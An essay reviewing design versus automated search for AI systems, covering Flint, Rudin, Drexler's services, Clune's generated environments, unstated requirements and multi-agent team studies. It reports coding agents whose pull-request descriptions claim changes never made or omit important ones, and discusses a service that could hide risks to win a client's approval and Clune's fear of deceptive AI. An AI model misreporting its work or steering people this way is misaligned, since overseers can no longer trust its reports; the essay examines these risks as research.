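The computer scientist Danny Hillis had produced a sorting program by search long before. In MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson recalls that the program Hillis evolved sorted well, but its code was "inscrutable and mysterious". Jurvetson calls the general problem "subsystem inscrutability". Engineers may know exactly how they evolved a system without knowing how it works inside, so they can't easily improve a part of it or move that part to another system.

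Jurvetson anticipates much of Flint's essay but views evolution more favorably. He regards designed systems as predictable and efficient but easily broken, and evolved ones as robust and well adapted to their environment. That robustness may not extend to conditions that played no part in the selection, and Flint has the same worry about long lists. Jurvetson doubts that anyone can easily combine the two approaches and leaves open whether it is possible at all.

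### The argument and its conclusion

Flint's case against search comes down to four steps:

1. To trust a complex artifact, people need to understand how it works.
2. To understand it, they need to be able to break it into parts that they can understand.
3. A search has no reason to produce artifacts that break into such parts, because it ranks candidates only by how well they perform.
4. Search therefore yields effective artifacts that nobody can justifiably trust.

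Flint wants researchers to automate design itself rather than go back to designing everything by hand. A computer would produce artifacts together with helpful stories about them, fast enough to compete with search. Search speeds up as computers do, while human design moves at the pace of human thought, so companies will be tempted to use whatever search produces. In the comments on Flint's related essay *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, one reader agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but added that in AI, search was far outperforming it.

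### Trust without understanding

Flint accepts that tests alone can be enough for simple artifacts. His example of a complicated one is an aircraft, which the American aviation regulator approves partly on the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works. But people also trust things they don't understand, as doctors did with aspirin, Zittrain's example. A reader on LessWrong, the discussion site where the essay appeared, pointed out that farmers have bred plants and animals for about 10,000 years with hardly any design.

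The sharpest reply was about the sorting example. One reader would choose the network over a person if it had been tested several million times and its inputs stayed the same in use. The reader noted that nuclear plants depend on human operators, whose brains nobody can take apart to check, and argued that the better remedy is a system in which a single wrong answer isn't a catastrophe. Flint conceded that his demand for perfection was unrealistic, but maintained that advanced AI systems must have some properties at every moment, and that testing from the outside cannot establish them.

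Another reader suggested a formal proof, which would let people rely on code they cannot follow. This works for sorting, where anyone can state exactly what counts as success. I can't see how the electricity company would define success that exactly for "do not mislead customers".

Flint's first step is therefore too strong. Tests can justify trust if they resemble later use and if somebody can catch and repair the mistakes. People can also guarantee one property of a system without understanding the rest. The electricity company cannot prove that its assistant will never promise a refund, but it can make sure that the assistant never pays one by giving it no access to the payment system. An auditor can confirm this without knowing anything about the model. Flint's claim still matters for the many requirements that can't be met by withholding a tool.

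### Rudin's simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shares Flint's dislike of explanations added afterwards, but would rather make the model simple enough to need none. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that an explanation that agrees with an opaque model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin calls it a "myth" that a model people can read must be less accurate.

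Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

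COMPAS is an odd example to use against search, however. Rudin explains that experts designed it by hand and that it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. By reading the models, the team found faults in the data and corrected false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

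Rudin also gives a reason why readable models should often exist. A finite dataset can't single out one best model, so many different models score close to the best. If that group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

Later evidence supports a weaker version of her claim. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones. *Transparent AI* (2025) warns that the gap may widen when the data have many dimensions or the patterns are subtle. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those requiring small models take much longer to train. They did not test opaque models, so their results don't show how much accuracy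 is lost by using readable ones.

Most of this evidence concerns tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. For pictures, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from, but Flint notes that their early layers remain opaque. Nobody has a readable substitute for the language model in the electricity company's assistant. For the router, though, a handful of rules might direct questions as well as a trained classifier would.

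Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a version of this rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model. Rudin also suggests a milder rule that would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. If the electricity company followed the milder rule for each component, an auditor would at least know how accurate the rejected alternatives were.

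Her work weakens Flint's second step, because people can understand a three-rule model without dividing it into parts. Flint replies that this applies only to tools like hammers. A 3D printer is hard to understand just by looking, but easy with a good manual, and he wants machines and manuals made together. Dividing a system into parts isn't always enough either. Hua and colleagues' planner and solver were separate components with obvious jobs, and the trouble came from how they worked together. Flint's definition allows for this by limiting the construction between parts, but he doesn't say how to measure that limit.

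### Can a search produce understandable parts?

Flint supports his third step by arguing that most valid computer programs are tangles, so a process that ignores comprehensibility will almost certainly produce one.

Several readers answered that evolution is also a blind search, yet animals have hearts, bones and digestive tubes, whose jobs people can work out. Separate parts may even help a search, because the search can change one part without spoiling the others. *Book Review*, an essay on Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, describes how the book helped change its author's belief that organisms and neural networks need not have any structure humans can follow. Flint replied that separate parts are only half of what he wants. He said people also need stories about the parts, and that after centuries of work they are still piecing together the story of how a tree works.

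Rudin's three rules are a more serious problem for Flint, because a search found them. Her program looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so removes at least one percentage point of error. This search does have a reason to produce something readable, because a person put that reason into the score. Flint knew this work and praised it, so his third step is best read as a claim about what people usually ask a search to do.

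Asking for comprehensibility is hard, though. Flint points out that size is a poor measure of it, since people easily follow complicated social situations and struggle with short pieces of abstract algebra. He also reviews an attempt by Mike Wu and colleagues to train medical networks so that a simple decision tree could imitate them. The tree agreed with the network in 85–90% of cases but was no help in the rest. Even where the two agreed, the network may have reached its answer differently.

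The argument from numbers is also weaker now, because a design agent built on a language model doesn't pick programs at random from all the valid ones. It was trained on code that people wrote, so its first attempts consist of named functions with comments. But selection by score does nothing to preserve this structure, and after fifty rounds of patches a program could work for reasons its comments no longer describe.

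### Do language models now do what Flint wanted?

Flint wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to automate design, and that factorization was the more mysterious half of it. Language models now write a function, name it and describe it in a sentence, all in a single step. Hu and colleagues cite the readability of such code as an advantage of their design agent.

One reply to the essay suggests that some things work because of the story that guided their construction, while others work because they survived testing. If a program searches for an artifact and a story together, the story may sound right without being the reason the artifact works. Flint agreed that such a search could not tell a faithful story from an unfaithful one, but he hoped that building both piece by piece would avoid the problem.

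Researchers have begun to check how often the stories are true. A coding agent submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change with a written description for a human to review. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 406, or 1.7%, had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406, and the rate for the other four agents combined was 0.8%.

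The 1.7% is probably too low. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that checks, for example, whether the kinds of file a description mentions actually changed. Two of them labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score had missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and that about a quarter of its alarms were false. They then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4% the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out important changes. Some of the false claims may be plans for work the agent never finished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty.

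People write inaccurate descriptions too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions resemble the code slightly more closely than people's do, scoring 0.825 to 0.782 on one measure of similarity in meaning and 0.936 to 0.929 on another. These measures would probably miss a description that uses the right words but gets the effect of the change wrong.

So agents mostly describe what changed accurately, but Flint's stories should also let somebody build on a part without being surprised by it. An auditor would also want the design rationale, which even a perfect account of how a part works can omit. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends that the makers of agents train them to convey the intent, scope and rationale of the whole change, rather than just string together notes on individual edits. However well an agent or a human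 designer documents the electricity company's assistant, the documentation will not explain the language model inside it, which is no more a comprehensible artifact than the network that tells dogs from cats.

Flint also tried a small experiment on himself. Over three days he spent about five hours writing a program to set up cloud-computing projects, stopping every ten minutes to note what he was doing. It didn't feel like a search. A search needs its objective before it starts, and he was still working out what he wanted as he wrote. For example, he decided what should happen when a project had no billing account only when he reached that part of the code. A coding agent that reaches the same gap can stop and ask, or it can choose for itself. If it chooses, it has set a requirement, and the owner may learn of it only if the agent's description mentions the choice.

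## Drexler and Clune on which decisions stay with people

A coding agent that fills a gap in its instructions makes a decision that its owner might have wanted to make. Two proposals from 2019 differ on how many such decisions people should hand over. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could do nearly all the work of developing AI while people still choose what it builds. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposes automating even the choice of what an AI should learn to do.

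### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, whereas many writers at the time imagined a single agent that keeps rewriting itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, with limited time and resources. Developing a new service is itself a task, so AI can do that too. Drexler calls the full collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He argues that it could do everything people want from the self-rewriting agent, leaving little practical reason to build one.

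Drexler describes three ways people can take part in development. Participation means carrying out some of the steps, guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for trouble so they can intervene. Only participation has to slow the work down, so in basic research, such as the search for better training methods, people could give it up and keep the other two. He expects people to stay closely involved in developing applications that affect the world directly, like the electricity company's assistant, because finding out what people want is part of the job.

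Drexler sketches how an automated engineering service would work. The client describes what she needs in ordinary language. One component turns the conversation into an informal concept, and another turns that into a formal specification, going back to the client to refine it. The service then generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints, including some the client never mentioned. To supply the unmentioned ones, Drexler suggests a model that predicts what people approve of, trained on news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to events. If the model predicts that people will care about something but can't reliably predict whether they would approve, the service should ask.

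The client then chooses among several designs with different costs, benefits and risks. Drexler wants the service to have no incentive to push her towards one of them. Suppose a proposal is worth V if she accepts it and zero if she refuses, and she accepts with probability p. A service trained to produce results maximises the expected value, pV, so it can gain by hiding a risk to raise p. Drexler would train it to maximise V alone. A proposal worth 100 with a 50% chance of acceptance would then beat one worth 80 with a 90% chance, even though its expected value is lower (50 against 72). He warns that competition may still favour services whose advice is merely appealing.

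### Clune's generated environments

Clune expects learning to replace hand design throughout AI, as it did in image recognition. Researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures, until networks that learned their own features overtook these detectors from about 2012. The AI-generating algorithm Clune proposes would search for network architectures, learn how to learn, and generate the environments in which the AI trains. Each environment includes a reward function, which defines success there. He would thus automate the evaluation function, which people supply in most of the methods described so far.

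Clune's reason is that a fixed target can mislead a search when the goal is very ambitious. Nobody could breed intelligent life from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, because every bacterium would score zero and there would be no way to choose between them. Scores can also improve without bringing the search closer to its goal. Clune argues that rewarding engineers for heating food ever faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. He suggests rewarding the generator for producing environments that are neither too easy nor too hard and in which skills from earlier environments help. Nobody would then need to specify what the AI should finally be able to do.

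Clune also describes a milder version, where a person names a target task and the algorithm generates training that leads up to it. He thinks this could be useful when the learner is already fairly close to the target. His later work with Hu and Lu on agent search is closer to this version, since people supply the tasks and the scoring method.

| | Drexler's services | Clune's AI-generating algorithms |
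| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated to AI | interpreting requests, designing, building, testing, monitoring and upgrading systems | architectures, learning algorithms, training environments and their reward functions |
| Kept by people | objectives, the choice among options, oversight and, for some time, the definition of search spaces | the starting ingredients, the rule for judging environments and, in the milder version, the target task |
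| Risks the author names | easier construction of dangerous agents, misuse, disruption, addictive products, unplanned agent-like behaviour among services | sudden loss of control, values unlike people's, systems nobody understands, suffering in simulated agents |

Clune considers his own proposal more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. A simulated world that rewards ruthless competition might produce a violent or deceptive AI, and the first scientist to succeed might realise it only afterwards. He published anyway, partly because he thinks that society will take this path if it turns out to be the fastest, and that it is better off knowing the risks. He leaves open how to keep the generated environments relevant to people.

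Clune's argument about misleading targets is persuasive for discovering something nobody can yet describe. It is less persuasive for the electricity company, which knows roughly what a good answer to a billing question looks like but has difficulty stating everything it wants. Drexler doubts that explicit instructions would be enough, so his proposal depends on how well the services infer the rest and recognise when to ask.

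### Will the services turn into agents?

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would surpass people at many tasks before any single system surpassed them at everything. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like a single goal-directed agent. He also suspected that the services model would fit an early stage of AI well, but less well once AI became dangerous.

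Drexler argues in the report that broad abilities come from combining narrower ones. A self-driving car, for example, has separate components for vision and planning, which engineers can test individually and reuse. Responding to a similar criticism after large language models appeared, he wrote that the services model was a way to implement general intelligence, not a substitute for it. Events since 2019 partly support each side. A single language model now translates, writes code and holds a conversation, and Drexler has acknowledged that the technology developed very differently from anything he anticipated. Yet developers still combine that model with separate tools, memories and checkers, much as he described.

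In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen objects on economic grounds that an AI will be less capable and less valuable if it may only offer information, and people must approve and carry out every action, than if it acts and learns from acting. A company that insists on approval would lose business to one that doesn't. Drexler accepts this for decisions where speed matters, such as missile defence and financial trading. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system able to make an excellent decision could just as well offer a person several excellent options. People can also approve in advance a strategy that includes instant reactions.

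This answer works well for a board choosing among three plans, but less well for a designer that tests a thousand candidates and makes many small choices along the way. None of these choices looks strategic, though some may determine the system's purpose. Drexler's claim that self-directed agents offer no compelling value also applies better to society than to individuals. Someone who wants more money has an obvious reason to build an agent that pursues it without limit, and Drexler himself says such agents present particularly difficult problems.

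Drexler later developed his approach into the open agency model, in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the plans that people choose. He did not dismiss the dangers of agents; the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that their importance is "assumed, not debated". The commenter adds that anyone who can build a safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent, with or without tools among its parts, so the danger is hardly an argument against research on tools in particular.

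Ngo and Branwen mainly dispute what kind of system will emerge. Even if the services never turn into an agent, one of them still has to translate the client's words into a formal specification and handle whatever she left out.

### What models do with requirements nobody stated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such omissions. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they drew up 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about bad weather or making the text easy to skim. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. Short programs or a language model checked whether each answer met each requirement. In a sample that people also checked, the language model agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

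The models Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met many requirements that the prompt had left out. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98% of answers satisfied it, which happened in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. Leaving a requirement out reduced the rate at which answers met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

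These guesses were also less stable than the models' behaviour on stated requirements. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the requirement was unstated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly double the proportion for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to give easily skimmed answers. A company could therefore test its assistant, find that it does something sensible without instruction, and lose that behaviour at the next update even if its prompt stays the same.

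Writing every requirement into the prompt, however, can make models less likely to meet each one. The models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated only one at a time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. At GPT-4o's rate, a typical answer breaks nearly three of the 19. Some requirements conflicted, but Yang and colleagues also found large drops among requirements with no obvious conflict.

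They then let a program choose which requirements to state. With twenty requirements, it could try only nine of the 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible subsets. It scored each prompt by the average rate at which answers met all the requirements, including those the prompt didn't state. Choosing requirements this way raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41–45%. Another optimiser, which rewrote the prompts using the same kind of score, raised accuracy by 5.8%. Two standard prompt optimisers, which didn't check each requirement separately, did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on travel advice.

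In this experiment, automation helped people get more of what they had asked for because they had a complete list of requirements and a way to check every item. However, the first program dropped an average of 52.8% of the requirements from the prompt, so an auditor who read only the finished prompt would find fewer than half of them. The average score also treats every requirement as equally important. A travel assistant could lose 20 points on visa reminders, gain 30 on easy skimming, and score higher overall.

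GPT-4o helped write the list by extracting requirements from existing prompts, suggesting possible failures and examining the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then selected the requirements they considered important. An AI can evidently help people find requirements they would otherwise have missed, though Yang and colleagues did not test how well this works for real developers. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may guess better and follow longer lists. In the study, o3-mini guessed more often than Llama, but a model that guesses well still supplies a default that the owner did not choose.

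Drexler wants the service to ask when it is unsure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models responded to incomplete requests by hedging, refusing, clarifying or questioning the user. But Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to detect that a request was ambiguous, and a system cannot ask about an ambiguity it has not detected. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* also describes a system that improved responses by rewriting the user's instructions to fill in what was missing. That may suit someone planning a holiday, but if the instructions are for a system that will judge thousands of other people, the rewriting would settle questions that the system's owner ought to see.

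### "Approve loans accurately"

Suppose Lawrence's bank gives a design agent this instruction and no other. The following figures are invented. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay and 100 would default, and the agent considers four designs:

| Design | Good applicants refused | Loans that default | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 40 | 90% |
| B | 20 | 80 | 90% |
| C | 45 | 60 | 89.5% |
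| Approve everyone | 0 | 100 | 90% |

Designs A and B are equally accurate, and so is a program that approves everybody. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong refusal does harm r and a default does harm d, the total harm is 60r + 40d under design A and 20r + 80d under design B. A is better whenever r is smaller than d. The bank might lose £5,000 on a default and only £500 in profit on a wrong refusal, in which case it would lose £180,000 less with A. An applicant who loses a house because of a wrong refusal would put r much higher.

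Now suppose 200 of the applicants are self-employed, and nine in ten of them would repay, as among the other 800. If half of the good applicants A refuses are self-employed, A refuses 30 of the 180 who would have repaid, or 16.7%, against 4.2% of the other good applicants. Design C refuses 5% of good applicants in both groups. A search for the highest accuracy discards C because it makes five more mistakes in total than A.

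The instruction also leaves out appeals. Design A refuses 120 of every 1,000 applicants, including those who would have defaulted. If all 120 appealed and each review took half an hour, the bank would need 60 hours of staff time, and that work would not raise the accuracy score. But appeals would give the bank information missing from its records, which show which loans default but rarely whether the people it refused would have repaid. A design agent that worked only from past loans would have plenty of evidence about borrowers who were wrongly approved and almost none about applicants who were wrongly refused.

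A person can set the resulting requirement, approve it, or overlook it. The head of lending sets it if she decides that one default is as bad as ten wrong refusals and has the agent use that ratio. She approves it if the agent proposes the ratio and she agrees. If the agent just maximises accuracy, it treats the two errors as equally bad, and she may never notice that there was a choice. The finished program could look the same whether she set the ratio or only approved it, so an auditor would need a record of who proposed it and which alternatives she saw.

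Approval can be a real decision. If the head of lending sees A, B and C side by side, with the refusals for each group, she can choose responsibly without writing a formula. She is also likely to examine three designs more carefully than a list of 20 requirements she is asked to sign. This is the strength of Drexler's proposal to offer people options. The proposal depends on what the designer shows her, though, and an agent that searched only for accuracy would have discarded C before she saw the list.

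### Whose requirements count

Other people besides the head of lending have something at stake. Good applicants want fewer wrong refusals, the bank's owners want fewer defaults, and the developers may prefer whatever they can measure easily. Drexler recognises that a model of human approval has to allow for such disagreement. He thinks the criteria may be fairly straightforward for a self-driving car but could be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A prediction that most people would approve of design A is a weak reason to choose it if the people who object are the applicants it would refuse.

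Even a small panel needs a rule for combining its members' views. Yang and colleagues kept any requirement that at least one of their three annotators selected. If three people each independently picked half of 40 proposed requirements, that rule would keep about 35 of them, a majority vote about 20, and a unanimous vote about five. Keeping anything that one person selects protects concerns that only one person has, but it also produces a long list, and the models in the study met a smaller share of their requirements as the list grew. Somebody then has to rank the requirements, and people who agreed on what belonged on the list may disagree about the order.

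Clune's full proposal gives outsiders even less to dispute, because the measures of success would change as the algorithm generated new environments. Applicants to the bank could at least dispute the ratio of r to d if the bank published it. They seldom help design the system that judges them. A regulator can represent some of their interests, for instance by forbidding the use of health data, but that doesn't determine how many wrong refusals are as bad as one default. If the developers don't raise the question either, a search that optimizes only for accuracy will treat one wrong refusal as equal to one default.

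## Systems of many agents, and whether they outgrow hand design

A company can set every requirement itself and still doubt that its engineers can design the system. The electricity company's six components allowed more than 500 million designs, and a system of many agents allows far more because each agent has its own model, prompt and tools. But engineers don't have to examine them all if they can tell beforehand which few are worth trying.

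### Teams compared with a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for a way to tell. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five architectures on four sets of tasks, which makes 180 configurations. Two further sets, for which one of the models was no longer available, bring the total to 260. The architectures were:

- Single agent: one agent does all the work and remembers everything done so far.
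- Independent: several agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, an agent that directs others, splits the task, hands out the parts and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another in rounds until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

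Tools and prompts stayed the same throughout. These are the average success rates for three of the five architectures (Kim and colleagues give some results only as a percentage change, so a few figures are approximate):

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
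| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis suits a team because it splits into independent parts. In one run, one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. By contrast, making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research and office work, scoring 34.7% and 66.4%. On average, using a team lowered the success rate by 0.3%.

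The financial result may be partly due to extra computation. Kim and colleagues say they gave every architecture the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. But they report that centralised teams succeeded about as often overall as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%), with less than a third as many successes per token. If both figures are right, the teams used about three times as many tokens.

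### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused under each architecture. Taking a single agent as 1, they put centralised teams at 4.4, hybrid teams at 5.1, decentralised teams at 7.8 and independent teams at 17.2. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did, so the last figure does not mean that independent teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers.

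The order makes sense because an orchestrator reads each agent's work before using it, and nobody does this in an independent team. The rate at which teams left out facts they had already established was 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. But more communication did not always help. Hybrid teams had the highest rate of misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

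It is less certain whether spreading errors explain why some teams do worse. Kim and colleagues found that this measure had no significant effect on success once they accounted for the other measures. But the test was weak, because they used a single value per architecture for all six sets of tasks, which left only five values to analyze.

### A rule for choosing an architecture

From these results Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the score of a single agent on the same task and several measures of coordination. It yields a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The effect of adding agents is proportional to

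0.040 − 0.236z

where z is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The expression reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is less exact than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other number is exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Office work is also an exception, since a single agent scored 62.9% and a decentralised team still improved on it. But the threshold was right for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set that Kim and colleagues added later.

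They call this their most robust finding, but their own checks don't support it that strongly. Results from the same set of tasks tend to resemble one another, and when they adjusted for this, the effect of the single agent's score remained significant. That shows only that teams also do well on tasks that suit a single agent. The −0.236 estimate, their evidence that extra agents help less as the single agent improves, became what they call a directional pattern.

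The full equation picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, and an equation that used only the model's ability was right 54% of the time. But the held-back configurations came from the same sets of tasks as the rest, so a person who reused whatever had worked for another model on those tasks might also have done well. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set of tasks and predicted its success rates from the others, the equation did poorly.

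Where such a rule holds, it greatly reduces the need for search. The electricity company could build a single agent, measure how often it succeeds, and add an orchestrator only if the score is low and the work splits into independent parts. The company would then test only two or three designs, in line with Anthropic's advice to try a single agent first. An auditor could also check the reason for the final design, because the company can show the single agent's score and the published comparison.

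But the rule only selects among five layouts and can't produce a new one. It also doesn't specify the prompts, the memory or what the orchestrator should check, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the prompts for each architecture might have changed their results. Most of the company's possible designs come from varying such details, and the programs in the next section search through them.

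### How large a useful team gets

Hand design would become harder if the best systems needed hundreds of agents. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues they did not. The number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, grew faster than the team:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. For ten agents the formula predicts about 157 turns. If they share the average budget of 4,800 tokens, each turn gets about 31 tokens, or roughly a long sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent has too little room to reason once a team exceeds three or four. Their own tests with up to nine agents were a little kinder to large teams. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier in a decentralised team.

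*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for web development, where teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent. This measures token efficiency rather than the quality of the websites, and total token use kept rising as the team grew.

An engineer can draw a team of seven or eight agents on a whiteboard. But these limits depend on a fixed budget and on models that communicate in ordinary text. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. A bigger team might be worthwhile with a larger budget and a model trained to direct others.

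### What goes wrong inside a team

Even a small team of agents can fail in ways its designer did not expect. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues produced what *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the first evidence-based classification of such failures. They collected more than 200 traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did and said, from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Six experts helped label the traces. They built the categories from what they read, revised them as they compared labels, and ended with 14 kinds of failure.

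Agreement between the labellers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the labellers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed in 94% of cases. So people can apply the categories consistently, although they could still agree on the wrong cause.

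The 14 kinds fall into three groups:

| Group | Share | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 41.77% | disobeying the task description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Coordination | 36.94% | not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 21.30% | inadequate checking of the output |

People who favour automation can cite the largest share of failures as evidence that engineers write poor instructions and assign roles badly, but that share also includes agents that did not follow clear instructions, which is at least partly a failure of the model. Where the task description was unclear, an automated designer would have started from the same description. Finding out whether automated design does better would require comparing hand-designed and automatically designed systems on the same tasks.

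The percentages are also only as reliable as the boundaries between the groups. If one agent leaves out a fact, a second doesn't ask for it and a third doesn't check the answer, any of the three could have prevented the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets a failure have several labels for this reason. Its taxonomy is based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so a designer can't learn from it how often the same behaviour precedes a right one.

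Some failures may be predictable from a system's layout. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how three forecasting teams went wrong. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found real evidence. When they had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint. The paper concludes that predicting a team's likely failures from its specification alone "appears feasible". Three cases are few, but an experienced engineer could anticipate each failure from the layout.

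Other failures have simple remedies. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. A limit on rounds and spending would stop most of these, whoever designed the system.

### A team assembled for each task

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a person chose the layout and an orchestrator then divided each task. The Chinese company Moonshot AI leaves more of the design to the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of its models, describes Agent Swarm, a mode in which the model decides as it works whether to create sub-agents, how many to create, and what each should do. According to Moonshot's launch announcement, Agent Swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps, and nobody defines the roles or workflow in advance.

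Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is adjusted towards whatever earned a higher reward. The sub-agents were earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot kept them fixed while the orchestrator learned. It did this because it is hard to tell from a wrong final answer which agent made the mistake, and the answer can be right even when some agents worked badly. With the sub-agents fixed, only the orchestrator's decisions had to improve.

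The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the first part, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But rewarding it for creating sub-agents could lead it to create large numbers of them without dividing the work usefully. The second part discouraged this by rewarding finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result.

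Moonshot also limited what it calls critical steps, which measure how long a task takes when agents work at the same time. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the electricity company wants to compare the tariffs of 12 rivals, and each rival takes ten steps to research. One agent would need 120 steps. An orchestrator that creates 12 sub-agents in one step needs 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. If it gives four rivals to the same sub-agent, it needs 1 + 40 = 41. Adding more sub-agents reduces the count only if it shortens the longest job.

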